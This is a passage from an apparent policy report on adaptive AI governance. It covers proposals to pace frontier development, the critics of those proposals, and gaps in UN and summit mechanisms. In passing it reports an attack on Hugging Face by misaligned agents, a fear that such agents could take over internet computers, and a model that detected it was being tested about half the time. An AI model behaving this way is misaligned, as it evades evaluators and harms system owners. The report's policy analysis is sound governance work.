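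Under the ladder, the unelected experts who write the briefs and confirm the alarms would have real power over the agenda, because they would decide when governments have to meet. An AI forum should let them require a meeting but leave any decision about the rules to governments. In the EU, an elected parliament can block a new threshold. The mpox decision is less reassuring, because one unelected official overruled an unelected committee. The forum should also publish the experts' reasons, including those of any who disagreed.

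Businesses have a good case for stable law. A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that its slower rivals saved. If this happens often, companies will sensibly wait to see whether each rule survives before they comply, and no rule will work. But companies can plan for change if they know when it may come. Governments could revise annexes on one fixed date a year, apply changes only to models whose training starts later, and keep the faster route for emergencies. Small firms would still bear more of the cost, because they have fewer lawyers to follow the revisions, so they should get longer deadlines where the danger is low enough.

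### Pacing frontier development

The most ambitious proposal is to let companies build more capable systems only as fast as evidence of safety allows. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability are developed, in one country or worldwide. A week before its publication, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies released an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

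In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents can behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced systems go wrong. But he argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety research.

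Amodei's account of pacing is a direct answer to the Collingridge dilemma. He describes a period when a technology is advanced enough to study but still young enough to change, and pacing is meant to make that period longer.

An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps: give outside evaluators the same access as employees, set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that they needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

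The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and turned to legislation. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that under these proposals the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

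The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety or security by January. Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

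The waiting period ends on a set date, whatever researchers have found by then, whereas under the safety thresholds a company must wait until it produces the evidence, which could take a week or several years. Each approach has its own critics.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Suppose, for example, that a company builds a new generation of models every six months. If it stopped all work during a 90-day wait, each generation would take nine months, and it would build four in three years instead of six. But the company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The wait is still longer than the access period in a June 2026 executive order, under which American developers may voluntarily give their government access to models for up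 to 30 days before release.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models one by one, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model partly supports their concerns. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over Astra's hacking skills, that about half the time the model could detect that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it although the testers couldn't say whether it was safe.

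A dangerous test result is much better evidence than a reassuring one, so thresholds are more useful for stopping a company than for clearing it to continue. A pacing law would have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If the company may go ahead, the law does little in the cases that matter most, but if it has to wait, the law could become the indefinite pause that Amodei rejects.

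In the United States, Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit AI that improves itself until there are federal safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. This is a trigger in reverse, since meeting the condition would lift a ban instead of starting one. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban is the opposite of adaptive governance, but it may be reasonable if a mistake could never be corrected.

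Other critics object to who would be in control. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing would either earn far less than the people they check and hope to join them, or depend on the same investors for their pay. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that costly rules would stifle new competitors, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the second essay. But he says that the only federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

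These are good arguments against leaving pacing to the companies, but they apply much less to a law that pays evaluators from public funds. American competition law is another reason not to leave pacing to the companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The cartel objection is harder to answer fully, because any duty with a fixed cost burdens small companies more. Applying the rules only above a high capability threshold would exempt most newcomers, at least until they reached the frontier.

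*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody yet knows how pacing would work, and warns that policymakers who want it in a hurry will adopt a flawed version. The US and Chinese governments, which matter most, are also unwilling. President Trump refused a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A global forum can't overcome that unwillingness, but its members could agree on what evidence would justify slowing down, which would give the two governments a starting point after a worse accident.

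### What the Dialogue and the summits have today

| Tool | Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The Global Digital Compact review, which covers the two bodies but no rules on AI | None |
| Expiry date | None | None |
| Adjustable annex | None | None |
| Trigger | None | Companies' own thresholds under the Seoul commitments |
| Emergency meeting | None, but the Panel can publish a brief at any time | None |

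The most useful entry is the Panel's power to publish briefs. Resolution 79/325, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), lets the Panel write them "as it deems necessary", so it needs nobody's permission to react to an accident. But governments don't have to read a brief or meet to discuss it. The resolution provides for one session of the Dialogue a year and no extra ones. The General Assembly and the Security Council can discuss AI at any time, though any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a decision there. The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which would be quick but would not include other countries.

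The gaps result partly from the Dialogue's design. It doesn't negotiate rules, so it has no text that could include an annex or an expiry date. None of the four areas of convergence that UN ODET lists from Geneva concerns how governments should revise their agreements.

Governments could add two of the tools without a treaty. The "common understandings" due in 2027 could name a date for their own review and a body to carry it out. The General Assembly could also let the co-chairs call a one-day online session within two weeks of any brief that the Panel marks as urgent. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and deciding which briefs are urgent would be a small one.

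Adjustable annexes and binding triggers will have to wait for a text with some legal force, which is more likely to come from national laws or a smaller group of countries. In the meantime, the co-chairs could hold a rehearsal in New York based on the July 2026 attack. They could give delegations the facts in the order they became public and ask each delegation whom it would have called, on what day, and with what authority.
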